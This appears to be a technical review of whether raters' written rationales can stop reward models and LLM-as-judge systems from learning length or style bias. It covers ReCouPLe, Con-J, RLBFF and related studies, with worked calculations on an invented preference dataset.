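Even if the direction encodes only correctness at first, training will change it. The model initially predicts that raters will choose the longer response in 65% of the first group and 35% of the conflict pairs. The true figures are 95% and 80%, so the first training step puts some weight on length. If nothing else constrains the direction, training ends with the same weights on length and correctness as training on labels alone, but the developer calls their sum "correctness".

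Hwang and colleagues' robot method is partly vulnerable to this problem, because they freeze the language model that turns the rationale into a direction but train the network that places the robot's behaviour along that direction. They acknowledge that the method assumes reliable rationales.

Preventing the direction from encoding length may not be enough, because other features correlate with length. Suppose the longer response also has more bullet points in 90% of the invented pairs, regardless of which response is correct or chosen. A model that could not use length but could count bullet points would agree with 81% of the labels, well above the 65% it could reach with correctness alone. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes this risk in real reward models. When a model relies on several correlated features that each carry some information about quality, correcting for one can shift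 training pressure to the others.

Outside information about correctness would teach the model to prefer correct responses over longer ones. If a fact-checker labelled 240 additional conflict pairs, always in favour of the correct response, the combined 640 conflict pairs would have 320 labels for the longer response and 320 for the shorter. With more than 240 additional pairs, the model would choose the correct response in conflict pairs. The raters' rationales could not replace the fact-checker's labels, because the raters write the same sentence on every pair.

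### When a rationale is evidence of what drove the label

In the invented dataset, the rationale predicts the label perfectly but is no evidence of what drove it. A rationale is evidence of what drove a label only if raters would write it more often when one factor drove the label than when another did.

Suppose that raters cite correctness 90% of the time when correctness drove their choice and 60% of the time when length did. Before reading the rationale, we think each driver is equally likely. If the rationale cites correctness, Bayes' rule gives the probability that length drove the choice:

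$$P(\text{length} \mid \text{cites correctness}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5} = 0.40$$

The rationale lowers the probability that length drove the label only from 50% to 40%. We would suspect length more strongly from the start in a conflict pair where the rater chose the longer response. If we started at 95%, the same rationale would lower the probability to 93%.

A rationale that omits correctness is stronger evidence of what drove the label than one that cites it, because correctness is the reason raters are expected to give. Raters leave it out 40% of the time when length drove the label and only 10% of the time when correctness did, so an omission raises the probability that length was the driver from 50% to 80%.

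If the two rates are equal, the rationale changes nothing. They are equal in the invented dataset, where raters cite correctness every time, and they could also be equal with sincere raters. In the PRISM data, Chen and colleagues found that length was one of the features most strongly associated with how factual and informative participants rated their chosen response. If length makes a response *seem* more accurate, a rater swayed by length may be just as ready to write "more accurate" as one who checked the facts.

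The overall share of rationales that cite correctness is not enough to work out how often raters cite it when correctness drove the label and how often they cite it when length did. Suppose each drove half of the HelpSteer2-Preference labels. If raters cited correctness 61.4% of the time for both kinds of label, a rationale citing correctness would leave the probability that length drove the label at 50%. But the same overall share could arise if they cited it for 90% of correctness-driven labels and 33% of length-driven ones, and the probability would then fall to 27%. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need rationales for labels whose drivers they already knew.

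Most methods for scoring rationales measure whether the rationale helps a model predict the label. The invented rationale would score very well on this measure because it states which response won. *RORA* (2024) treats this as leakage and aims to score only the part of a rationale that does not give the label away.

In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) define a vacuous rationale as a sentence that merely combines the question and the answer. For example, if the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", the vacuous rationale is that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. To score a rationale, they train one model to predict the label from the vacuous sentence alone and another to predict it from the vacuous sentence plus the rationale. The score is how much higher the label's log probability is under the second model. On a set of common-sense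 questions, this metric gave vacuous rationales low scores, while two earlier metrics gave them high scores.

The rationale "The chosen one is more correct" should score about zero on this measure, since it adds only the word "correct" to the label. But a positive score does not show that a rationale is true, because a rationale for a wrong answer can also score above zero if it supports that answer and adds new information. For example, a rater could add the false claim that the long answer about Canberra gives the right date for parliament's move.

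### What the example leaves out

The reward model in the example starts untrained and learns two weights. Real judges start as language models trained on a great deal of text, and may already encode the fact that parliament moved to Canberra in 1927. Ye and colleagues represent this advantage as a regularisation penalty for moving the model's parameters away from their starting values. They assume that these values are closer to good judgement than random ones would be.

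The same penalty can be applied to the model trained on the invented dataset. Suppose the model starts with a weight of 2 on correctness and 0 on length. Training adds a penalty to the average loss, equal to λ/2 times the squared distance between the model's current weights and its starting weights. A larger λ keeps the model closer to its starting weights.

| Penalty strength λ | Length weight | Correctness weight | Chance of preferring the longer response in a conflict pair |
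|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.17 | 0.78 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 1.27 | 1.13 | 53% |
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 1.33 | 40% |

With λ at 0.2, the model picks the correct response in conflict pairs, although the labels and rationales are the same as before. If a real judge trained on such rationales turned out less biased than expected, its earlier knowledge could be the reason, and the rationales might have contributed nothing. More training data can weaken this protection. If the total penalty stays the same while the dataset grows tenfold, λ falls from 0.1 to 0.01 relative to the average loss, and the chance of preferring the longer response in a conflict pair rises from 53% to 76%. A model that doesn't know the relevant facts would have no such protection.

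The example also limits each rater to one sentence. A rationale such as "the long answer wrongly dates parliament's arrival to 1901" makes a specific claim that someone can look up, which is usually easier than deciding which of two responses is more correct. Suppose every rater in the example cited a fact of this kind, and the cited fact was false whenever the rater had chosen the less correct response. A developer could then discard the 350 pairs with false rationales. Every remaining label would favour the more correct response, including in 80 conflict pairs, and a reward model trained only on these labels would learn to follow correctness.

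An imperfect check could still be enough. Before filtering, the conflict pairs contain 320 labels for the longer response and 80 for the shorter. If the check keeps all the true rationales and catches more than three-quarters of the false ones, fewer than 80 of the 320 labels will remain, and the model will choose the correct response in these pairs. If it catches less than three-quarters, the model will still choose the longer response.

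Real raters could also get past the check without writing anything false. A rater who liked the long answer about Canberra could truthfully praise its account of the rivalry between Sydney and Melbourne, and the label would stay in the dataset.

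## Can a stated rationale steer a scalar reward model away from length?

The best evidence that a stated rationale can steer a scalar reward model away from length comes from robotics, where rationales kept a reward model from relying on colour. Hwang and colleagues' method, ReCouPLe, trains a scalar reward model on both preference labels and rationales, and the trained model needs no rationale to score new behaviour.

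### How ReCouPLe uses a rationale

The T5 language encoder turns the task description into a vector *θ* and the rationale, such as "the cube is larger", into a vector *ψ*. A second network, the only part that training changes, turns the robot's trajectory into a vector *φ*. The reward is the inner product of *φ* and *θ*.

The method splits *φ* into a part that points along the rationale and a remainder at right angles to it:

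$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi \qquad\qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

The inner product of each part with *θ* gives two rewards, *r*∥ and *r*⊥, which add up to the total. Suppose the vectors had two dimensions, with *ψ* = (1, 0) and *θ* = (0.6, 0.8). A trajectory at (3, 4) would get 1.8 from the part along the rationale and 3.2 from the remainder. A trajectory at (1, 4) would get 0.6 and 3.2. The remainders are equal, so the rationale accounts for the whole difference in reward.

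Training pushes every pair towards this pattern with three losses. If the rater preferred A to B, and *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is the Bradley-Terry formula, they are

$$L_{\text{reason}} = -\ln \sigma\big(r_{\parallel}(A) - r_{\parallel}(B)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{eq}} = \big(r_{\perp}(A) - r_{\perp}(B)\big)^2$$

$$L_{\text{ratio}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{|r_{\parallel}|}{|r_{\parallel}| + |r_{\perp}| + \epsilon} - \alpha\right)$$

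The first term is the usual preference loss, applied only to the part along the rationale. The second penalises any difference between the remainders. The third keeps the rationale's share of the reward below a fraction *α*, so that the model cannot move the entire reward into that part. The small constant *ε* prevents division by zero. The total loss is a weighted sum of the three terms.

This version is ReCouPLe-EC, for "equality constraint". A looser version, ReCouPLe-IC, lets the remainders differ as long as the parts along the rationale differ more. It replaces the second loss with

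$$L_{\text{ineq}} = -\ln \sigma\big([r_{\parallel}(A) - r_{\parallel}(B)] - [r_{\perp}(A) - r_{\perp}(B)]\big) + L_{\text{BT}}$$

where the last term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the total reward.

### The cube experiment

In the main test, a simulated robot arm faced two cubes, one large and one small, one red and one blue. A program always labelled the trajectory that handled the larger cube as better and gave the rationale "the cube is larger". During training, the larger cube was always red in the Pick and Pull tasks and always blue in the Place and Push tasks. Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours and measured how often the reward model still favoured the larger cube, with 0.5 being the score expected from guessing.

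| Accuracy after the colour swap | Pick (trained on two tasks) | Place (trained on two tasks) | Pull (trained on four tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, each task separately | 0.540 | 0.830 | 0.867 |
| Bradley-Terry, tasks together | 0.600 | 0.820 | 0.907 |
| Auxiliary rationale loss (RFP) | 0.620 | 0.800 | 0.913 |
| ReCouPLe-EC | 0.820 | 0.940 | 0.860 |
| ReCouPLe-IC | 0.633 | 0.807 | 0.867 |

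The auxiliary loss, called Reason-Feature Preference (RFP), trains the model to score the preferred trajectory higher along the rationale's direction. The total reward can still depend on colour, which is probably why RFP helped so little. When Hwang and colleagues removed ReCouPLe's constraint on the remainder, average accuracy on Pick and Place fell from 0.872 to 0.726, close to RFP's average of 0.71. Most of ReCouPLe's benefit therefore came from ruling out other explanations of the label rather than from naming the right one.

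The strict version of ReCouPLe scored below every alternative on Pull, and the looser version barely beat RFP on Pick. The researchers think the strict version suits this experiment because one reason explains every pair.

ReCouPLe-EC needed few rationales, still scoring 0.783 on Pick with 75% of them missing. Doubling the data to 2,000 pairs per task raised its Pick score from 0.820 to 0.913. RFP gained more on Pick from the same doubling, rising from 0.620 to 0.760, although Hwang and colleagues write that the simpler methods hit a ceiling as data grows. The gap between ReCouPLe-EC and separately trained Bradley-Terry was larger when the models were given camera images instead of measurements. ReCouPLe-EC then scored 0.707 on Pick, while Bradley-Terry scored 0.167, which means it was following colour in most pairs.

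The design of the data probably contributed to these results. In every colour test, ReCouPLe was trained on at least two tasks between which the relationship between colour and preference was reversed. Both tasks share the rationale, so placing "red" along the rationale's direction would fit the labels for Pick but not for Place, whereas size fits both. On a single task, colour would fit that direction as well as size does, and none of the tests covers this case. In preference data, the effect of length may not reverse between tasks. For example, raters might favour longer answers to both history and cooking questions.

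### When the rater does not mention length

RFP adapts a method that Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) describe in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*. They asked people which of two mushrooms they preferred and also which mushroom's colour, shape or smell they preferred, then trained on a weighted sum of the two losses. The method also assumes that features a person doesn't mention did not matter. If a person names colour and shape but not weight, it swaps the two mushrooms' weights and keeps the label.

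This rule can correct the reward even when length drives many of the raters' choices and they write "more correct". Because they never mention length, the method would add a copy of each pair with the lengths exchanged and the same winner. In the invented dataset of 1,000 pairs from the previous section, the winner would then be the longer response in exactly half of the 2,000 pairs and the more correct one in 1,300. The length weight would fall to zero and the correctness weight would be ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62, the same as with a fact-checker who decides which response is more correct.

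That calculation is an inference, and it requires measuring correctness and swapping the responses' lengths without changing anything else. Peng and colleagues note that such swaps may be hard in text. Many individual labels would also be wrong. For example, the method would turn the original Canberra pair into a short answer with the wrong date, labeled better than a long answer with the right one. The correction works only because the more correct response is labeled better in most pairs.

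Peng and colleagues' results come from people whose reasons were likely to be accurate. Their method needed fewer comparisons to learn the reward than training on labels alone, most clearly when few features mattered. But the 36 participants in the user study received a scoring rule and used it to calculate each mushroom's tastiness, so they could see which features mattered. A rater comparing two AI responses has to work out what made one more appealing.

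Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, do make such length changes in text, using automated editing and a classifier that checks whether the meaning stayed the same. They use no rationales and do not always keep the label. If changing only the length reverses the reward model's choice in more than half of the rewritten comparisons, they treat the original preference as driven by length. They then match the winner's length to the loser's and label the former loser as better. This would label the Canberra pair correctly, provided the reward model prefers the correct date once the lengths match. Kim and colleagues report less length bias after training on these pairs, and more concise responses from the language model.

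### A feature the rater ignored and a feature the rater followed

The program that labelled the cube pairs ignored colour. In the Pick data, colour and size explained the labels equally well, so the rationale only had to favour one explanation over the other. The program would have labelled a new pair with a small red cube and a large blue one by size.

In the invented dataset, raters choose the longer response in 80% of conflict pairs, so more such pairs would only strengthen the evidence for rewarding length. To steer the reward model away from length, the rationale has to outweigh the labels.

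*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), by a separate team at MIT, uses language in another way. It trains robots on demonstrations paired with instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model marks which measurements of the scene are relevant, and training penalises any change in the reward when random noise alters an irrelevant one. The researchers chose a penalty because deleting the irrelevant measurements would make the method very sensitive to wrong marks.

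Suppose we treat length as irrelevant in the invented dataset because no rater mentions it, and add a penalty of λ times the absolute length weight to the average loss. With λ at 0.1, the model still gives the longer response a 68% chance of winning a conflict pair. That chance falls to 50% when λ is 0.24, and the length weight reaches zero only when λ is 0.36. If the longer response were the more correct one in every pair, as size and colour coincided in Pick, any λ above zero would remove the length weight. A developer who trusts the rationales could set λ high, but one who tunes it for the best fit to held-out labels would choose zero.

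The same comparison shows that a misdescribing rationale can be harmless. Within the Pick task alone, a rater who liked red and wrote "larger" would produce the same data as a rater who cared about size, so every method would learn the same reward from both. The raters' data would differ only on pairs where the driver and the stated reason favour different options.

### What a wrong rationale would do to ReCouPLe

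A penalty on measured length at least acts on length itself. If ReCouPLe's network read text and raters always wrote "more accurate", training could make that phrase's direction encode length, as the previous section explained. Hwang and colleagues did not test systematically wrong rationales, so we can only infer what their other losses would do in this case.

The constraint on the remainder, which helped a lot with the cubes, would do harm here. Any length signal left in the remainder would make the two remainders differ, and the model could avoid the penalty by moving that signal into the "more accurate" direction. The ratio loss would not prevent this, because the remainders can be large as long as they are equal. The model would satisfy all three losses while rewarding length, and its breakdown of the reward would attribute every preference to accuracy. The model might also favour length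 on new tasks where raters gave the same reason.

Existing reward models for language show how easily this could happen. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained six reward models on human preferences, then replaced each test prompt with the words "empty prompt". The models still matched 58% to 65% of the labels, about as many as with the real prompts. The longer response was preferred in 59.78% of the pairs, and the rewards rose with length. Since the models did about as well without the question, they were probably not judging whether the answers were correct.

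Hwang and colleagues did run one experiment with imperfect rationales. On Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks, they chose each rationale at random, with a reason more likely to be chosen the more it had contributed to the preferred trajectory's advantage. If one component had contributed 2 and another 0, their formula would select the second 12% of the time. ReCouPLe-EC still scored 0.663 on a new task, against 0.553 for RFP. These errors were milder than those of a rater who follows length but always writes "more accurate", because that rater never names length, while in the experiment the reason that contributed most was always the most likely to appear.

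Holding the remainder neutral can also cause problems when rationales are honest. A rater who mentions one good quality may have noticed three, and the strict version of ReCouPLe tries to remove the other two from the comparison. In a Meta-World test with several reasons and misleading background colours, the looser version scored 0.793 on the Push task and the strict version scored 0.713. Cai and colleagues similarly warn against always separating quality from length, since a user may have asked for a certain length.

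### Written feedback in reward models for language

Nobody appears to have tested ReCouPLe on text. The nearest work with human explanations is *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which used comments that annotators had written about individual responses. A language model converted the comments into principles with yes-or-no answers, such as "accuracy of information: yes". The researchers kept a principle only if all three annotators had raised something similar, which reduced 1.2 million judgements to about 100,000. They then trained a model to answer yes or no, given a prompt, a response and a principle. The reward is the log probability of "yes" minus that of "no", so the model writes no explanation and is about as fast as an ordinary scalar reward model.

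They compared it on RM-Bench with a Bradley-Terry model trained on preferences for similar prompts and responses. In RM-Bench's Hard split, the more stylish response is the wrong one.

| Reward model | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 89.2 | 64.2 | 78.5 |
| Yes or no, trained only on "helpfulness" | 85.3 | 72.2 | 79.9 |
| Yes or no, trained on many principles | 85.5 | 80.5 | 83.6 |
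| The same model, asked only about accuracy | 85.3 | 79.6 | 81.9 |

The 16-point gain on the Hard split is the best evidence that written feedback can make a language reward model less dependent on style. About half of that gain appeared with the "helpfulness" model, which used no specific reasons, only ratings that all three annotators agreed on. Changing the question and filtering the data therefore explain part of the improvement.

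The model also never learns which of two responses a rater preferred, so whether the comment is true matters more than what drove the preference. Agreement among annotators would not remove a false "accuracy: yes" if a long, confident answer had fooled all three. Human reviewers accepted 88.9% of the extracted principles by majority vote, but they compared the principles with the comments, not with the facts.

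The closest test of bad explanations used machine-written critiques. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024), a scalar reward model took a critique as input along with the response. Critiques raised accuracy in most cases, but those from a small model, LLaMa2-7B-Chat, lowered it for a reward model built on LLaMA-7B. Weak critiques can be wrong in many ways, so the drop in accuracy does not show whether the reward model relied more on length.

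More recent work often does without human explanations. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) trains a system to generate its own reasoning before scoring a response, and shapes that reasoning so that the score better predicts the labels. If length drove the labels, this training would presumably favor reasoning that tracked length. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead looks for the reasons behind a reward model's existing preferences, including shortcuts such as unnecessary length. It prompts for an explanation of the model's preference, "not which response is actually better". A rater who has to justify a choice may explain why one response is better, when the developer needs to know what drove the choice.

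## Does writing a rationale before the verdict protect a judge from biased labels?

In the experiment closest to this question, a judge that wrote a rationale before its verdict resisted biased training data better than a judge that wrote only a verdict, though it still picked up some of the bias. Ye, Li and colleagues (*Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, 2025; preprint title *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*) made the preferred answers in a set of math pairs wordier or more informal, then trained several reward models on the pairs. The judge learned from rationales written by a model rather than a rater, and the preferred answer was always correct. The experiment therefore didn't test the harder case of a rater who prefers a wrong answer, such as the long one about Canberra.

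### Where the judge's rationales come from

The method, Con-J, trains Qwen2-7B-Instruct on rationales that the model writes itself. For each pair of answers, the model writes eight judgements, each with a rationale and a verdict. A judgement counts as positive if its verdict matches the label, and as negative if its verdict contradicts the label or names no winner. In the main method, nobody checks the rationales.

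Sometimes all eight verdicts agree, which leaves no opposing judgements to compare. Ye and colleagues therefore also prompt the model for two rationales, telling it in one prompt that the first answer is better and in the other that the second is. The judgement that favours the label's winner becomes the positive example, and the other becomes the negative.

Training then uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the two judgements. If *π* is a judgement's probability under the model in training and *π*₀ its probability under an untrained copy, the loss for a positive judgement *j*⁺ and a negative judgement *j*⁻ is

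$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\left(\eta \ln \frac{\pi(j^+)}{\pi_0(j^+)} - \eta \ln \frac{\pi(j^-)}{\pi_0(j^-)}\right)$$

where *η* is a constant. Both ratios start at 1, so the loss starts at 0.69. If *η* is 1, doubling the probability of the positive judgement and halving that of the negative one lowers the loss to 0.22.

Before adding any bias, Ye and colleagues tested versions of Con-J on their own creative writing, math and code data.

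| Accuracy on unaltered data | Creative writing | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| Imitates positive judgements only | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| No rationales written to order | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| Scalar reward model | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.4 |
| Con-J, verdict only | 72.6 | 84.1 | 71.0 |
| Con-J, rationale then verdict | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |

Accuracy fell by 11 points in creative writing and almost 8 in math when the rationales written to order were left out, perhaps because the model could then learn nothing from many of the pairs. The verdict-only version did about as well as the final judge, so the rationales did not make the judge more accurate. Con-J's lead over the scalar model in creative writing must have come from something else, such as its use of an unmodified language model.

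Both ways of collecting rationales assume the label is correct. Suppose the rater prefers the long answer about Canberra, but the model has learned that parliament moved there in 1927 and picks the short answer in seven of its eight judgements. Con-J would treat those seven as negatives and the eighth as a positive. It would also prompt the model to justify the long answer and count that justification as another positive.

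The math data appear to contain a wrong label of this kind. One question asks for the date 30 days before August 12, 2021. Con-J chose an answer that gave July 13 with working over one that gave July 12 without any. The researchers list this verdict as incorrect, but July 13 is the right date. The method would have penalised this verdict in training.

### Adding bias to correct labels

For the bias experiment, Ye and colleagues kept only math pairs in which the preferred answer was correct and the other was wrong. They then had GPT-4o add one of two biases:

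- **Format.** GPT-4o rewrote the preferred answer in simple everyday language and the other in precise mathematical language, with instructions to keep the meaning and length the same.
- **Verbosity.** GPT-4o listed the key points of the preferred answer, and the researchers put this list at the end of that answer. It repeated what the answer already said.

They varied the share of training pairs that carried the bias, up to 100%. One test set contained the original answers. In a second, adversarial test set, they reversed the bias, for example by adding the list of key points to the wrong answer.

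Con-J outperformed the scalar model after training on biased data. On the adversarial test, it also did significantly better than the verdict-only judge when more than 20% of the training pairs had the format bias or more than 33% had the verbosity bias. On the original answers, the two judges had similar overall accuracy. But among judges trained with the verbosity bias in every pair, Ye and colleagues found a large difference that the averages didn't show.

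| Accuracy on the original answers | Preferred answer is longer | Preferred answer is not longer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale then verdict | 68.0 | 58.7 | 9.2 |
| Verdict only | 83.0 | 47.1 | 35.9 |

Accuracy was higher when the longer answer was correct, and writing a rationale cut that gap by about three-quarters. When the longer answer was not correct, the verdict-only judge did slightly worse than guessing and Con-J did better. But when the longer answer was correct, Con-J was 15 points less accurate than the verdict-only judge. These figures imply that Con-J would be more accurate overall only if the longer answer were correct in fewer than 43% of pairs.

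The gaps may also understate how much the judges relied on the bias. Each model matched more than 99% of the labels in the fully biased training data, where the preferred answer ended with a redundant list of key points. Many long answers in the original data would have had no such list, so a judge that had learned to prefer answers with one would often have been unable to apply that preference.

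Much of Con-J's advantage over the scalar model probably came from abilities the language model had before it was trained on the preference pairs. Ye and colleagues found that, with the format bias in a third of the training pairs, the untrained model was right on 85.6% of the adversarial test pairs where Con-J did better than the scalar model and 49.8% of those where Con-J did worse. But Con-J was still noticeably more accurate than the untrained model when up to two-thirds of the pairs carried the format bias, so it must also have learned something about correct answers from the biased data.

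That information was available because every label favoured a correct answer. Correctness and wordiness both explained the labels, as size and colour both did in the robot experiment. A rationale that pointed out a calculation error would usually have been true and would have named the property the researchers used to select the pairs.

### Is the rationale less biased than the label?

Ye and colleagues' argument that rationales take some of the bias off the verdict rests on a loss with two terms:

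$$L = -\sum \ln P(\text{verdict} \mid \text{rationale, pair}) - \sum \ln P(\text{rationale} \mid \text{pair})$$

The second term should push the model towards features of the answers that help it write the rationale, which may be more useful than features that only predict the winner. This argument holds only if the rationale contains better information than the label. In the 2024 preprint, Ye and colleagues claimed that it does, describing the rationale as "less influenced by the bias" than the verdict. In the published version, they dropped this claim and said only that predicting the rationale has a regularising effect.

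The claim is doubtful for Con-J because the label determines which rationales count as positive. The invented dataset from earlier shows the problem, although this calculation is an inference about the method and not something the researchers tested. Suppose that in its 400 conflict pairs, the untrained judge picks the shorter, correct response in six of every eight judgements:

| Conflict pairs in which raters chose | Positive judgements | Negative judgements | Comparisons per pair | Total comparisons |
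|---|---|---|---|---|
| The longer response (320) | 2 | 6 | 2 | 640 |
| The shorter response (80) | 6 | 2 | 2 | 160 |

Each comparison uses one positive and one negative rationale, so both kinds of pair supply two comparisons. Of the 800 comparisons, 80% train the judge to prefer a rationale for the longer response, the same as the share of labels that favour that response. The rationales written to order add one comparison per pair and leave the share at 80%. The untrained judge was right three-quarters of the time, but the filter removed that advantage.

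DPO may even push more of the bias into the rationale than into the verdict. The probability of a judgement is the probability of its rationale times the probability of the verdict given that rationale. Once the model has clearly written that the long answer is better, the matching verdict is almost certain and training can hardly raise its probability. So to favour the positive judgement, the model has to make that judgement's rationale more likely. The same happened with imitation in the invented dataset, where all the bias went into the rationale.

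The formula above also describes imitation, but Ye and colleagues give the imitation loss in Con-J only one millionth the weight of the DPO loss. The version trained with imitation alone barely improved on the untrained model.

A rationale can still be better than the label, because the label determines which answer the rationale supports but not the reasons the model gives. When the label is correct, a model with some mathematical ability can give a real reason, such as an arithmetic mistake in the other answer. A judge that learns to check for such mistakes will be less affected by an added list. When the label is wrong, a model asked to defend the long answer about Canberra must either falsely claim that the answer is more accurate or praise something else about it, such as its detail.

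Con-J's rationales became more correct with training. Six graduate students scored a sample for correctness on a five-point scale, and the average rose from 2.95 for the untrained model to 3.47 for Con-J. On a three-point scale for how clearly each rationale supported its verdict, the average fell slightly, from 2.91 to 2.87. Scores from GPT-4o showed the same pattern over six stages of training. Ye and colleagues suspect that training on labels improves the judge's verdicts more than its reasoning.

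A verdict can be better than its rationale. In one example, soldiers have built 350 metres of a 2,000-metre line on each of three days, and the question is how much they must build on each of the remaining two. The first answer miscalculates 2,000 minus 1,050 as 1,400, and the second correctly gets 475 metres a day. Con-J chose the second answer, but in its rationale it described the first as "straightforward and accurate" and never mentioned the mistake. If a judge can reach a correct verdict this way, something other than a good rationale protects some verdicts from bias.

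Rationale quality seems to matter somewhat. In a pilot, GPT-4o graded rationales from pairs where it agreed with the verdict, and the researchers trained one judge on 3,181 judgements with top marks and another on 3,181 with lower marks. The first judge was 67.6% accurate and the second 64.3%. Pairs with top marks may also have been clearer or easier to learn from, so the rationales may not account for the whole difference.

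### Earlier tests with spurious cues

Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) had already tested written explanations as a defence against misleading cues in ordinary classification. In *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, they used human-written explanations to train GPT-3 to write an explanation before its answer. For each task, they selected 1,000 training examples in which a cue predicted the answer perfectly, then tested the model on examples where the cue did not.

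One of their cues was length. For example, every offensive post in the training set was longer than a certain threshold, and no inoffensive post was.

| Task | No cue, answer only | No cue, explanation first | Length cue, answer only | Length cue, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the claim true? | 84.2 | 85.0 | 60.4 | 80.2 |
| Does the second sentence follow from the first? | 91.6 | 89.2 | 69.8 | 76.2 |
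| Is the post offensive? | 79.0 | 75.0 | 50.4 | 53.4 |
| Which sentence makes more sense? | 97.0 | 95.6 | 91.4 | 89.4 |

Explanations recovered most of the lost accuracy in checking claims but almost none in judging posts, where both models scored close to chance. They slightly lowered accuracy in the sentence comparison, which looks most like a preference judgement. However, the cue in that task was the total length of the input rather than which sentence was longer.

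Ludan and colleagues found that explanations generally helped most when the answer-only model relied heavily on the cue. Classifying offensive posts was an exception. The model relied strongly on length, but the gain was only 3 points, perhaps because the explanations contained too little information. In the paper's example of an inoffensive post, the explanation is that the post "does not imply anything offensive", which only restates the answer. A rater who writes "more correct" about every preferred response is similarly just restating the verdict.

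Ludan and colleagues also had GPT-3 write explanations after seeing the correct answer, as Con-J does and as Lai and colleagues do for their reference rationales. These explanations raised average accuracy by 8.3 points for claims and 10.1 for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Human explanations raised it by 10.0 and 13.1. Explanations that GPT-3 wrote for a given answer therefore worked almost as well as human ones, but the answers it was given were correct.

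Ludan and colleagues tested poor explanations by replacing each one with the explanation for another example with the same answer. Across the same two tasks and three cues, these irrelevant explanations still raised accuracy by 2.9 points, compared with 10.3 for the original ones. They suggest that even irrelevant text may distract a model from the cue.

For claims, the model depended on the cues more with irrelevant explanations than with proper ones. With irrelevant explanations, its answers followed the length cue (a correlation of 0.46) and went against a cue based on groups of similar inputs (−0.43). Positive and negative values partly cancel in the average correlation, which was 0.12 with irrelevant explanations and 0.25 with proper ones. If we ignore the signs, the average with irrelevant explanations is 0.40.

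Irrelevant explanations change at random from one example to the next, whereas raters who always credit accuracy for choices driven by length would repeat the same false association. We therefore can't assume that these misdescribing rationales would distract a model from length as irrelevant explanations would.

### When rationales stopped helping

With more training data, writing rationales can hurt instead of help. In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) used human-written rationales to train models to give an answer and then a rationale, which they call self-rationalization. They tested six models with between 140 and 774 million parameters on common-sense questions and on whether one sentence follows from another.

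Their cues occurred naturally in the data. In the sentence task, for instance, the two sentences usually contradicted each other when the word "nobody" appeared. A hard test set contained only examples in which such cues pointed to the wrong answer. Rationales made the BART and GPT-2 models more robust on the sentence task when there was little training data. With more data, up to 100,000 examples, they made all of these models except the largest BART worse on several measures, including the hard test set. Results were mixed for T5 and for the common-sense questions, although larger models within a family generally benefited more.

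For the largest BART model with 1,000 examples, proper rationales raised accuracy on the hard test set by 2.0 points, while shuffled rationales lowered it by 2.5. The drop has a standard error of 1.6, so the harm is uncertain. Most of the other measures also fell with shuffled rationales, which suggests that the benefit in Ross and colleagues' experiment depended on the rationales' content, not just on having more text to predict.

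The order of the answer and the rationale may explain part of the disagreement with Ludan and colleagues. In the 2022 experiment, the model answered before writing its rationale, so the rationale could influence the answer only through training. GPT-3 and Con-J wrote their rationales first and could use them to reach the answer. GPT-3 was also more than 200 times the size of the largest model in the 2022 experiment, and it learned from only 1,000 examples.

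Con-J shows that writing a rationale before the verdict can still help a 7-billion-parameter model trained on far more data, at least when the labels are correct. When the labels are biased, more data could weaken the protection against that bias, as it did in the invented dataset.

### Weaker biases in ordinary preference data

Natural length bias is weaker than the biases in most of these experiments. Ludan and colleagues varied the strength of one cue and found that explanations improved accuracy only when the cue's correlation with the answer was above 0.8. In the preference data that Cai and colleagues used, the longer response won about 60% of the time, a correlation of about 0.2. Even in the invented dataset, where the longer response wins 89% of the time, the correlation is 0.78, still below 0.8. This threshold may not apply to reward models, because it comes from a single task and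 cue, and Con-J's rationales helped on the adversarial test at much lower levels of bias.

On their unaltered data, Ye and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between judges with and without rationales. Rationales could still have changed which pairs the judges got right, as they did in the verbosity experiment, but Ye and colleagues did not break these results down by length. They also leave open whether resistance to bias explains Con-J's lead over the scalar model on realistic data.

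Researchers still find that generative judges favour longer answers and the answer they read first. Con-J showed no preference for the first answer, probably because Ye and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers in its training data. Shuffling doesn't affect which answer is better, but it is harder to change the length of an answer without affecting this.

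## Do wrong rationales only add noise?

Wrong rationales act as noise only when their errors are unrelated to the properties the model is learning to reward. In the invented dataset, 320 of the 350 false rationales are in the conflict pairs. The same number of errors spread at random would have a very different effect.

| | Longer response is more correct (600 pairs) | Longer response is less correct (400 pairs) |
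|---|---|---|
| False rationales when raters follow length | 30 (5%) | 320 (80%) |
| The same number spread at random | 210 (35%) | 140 (35%) |

If the errors were random, most rationales in both groups would be true. A judge that imitated them and always gave its most probable answer would identify the more correct response every time. When the errors correlate with length, the same judge is wrong in every conflict pair, although the rationales' overall error rate is still 35%.

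### Why more data cures only random errors

If errors are random, false rationales would equal or outnumber true ones in about a quarter of datasets with ten conflict pairs, but in only about one in a thousand datasets with 100. If raters follow length instead, adding pairs makes it more certain that false rationales will outnumber true ones.

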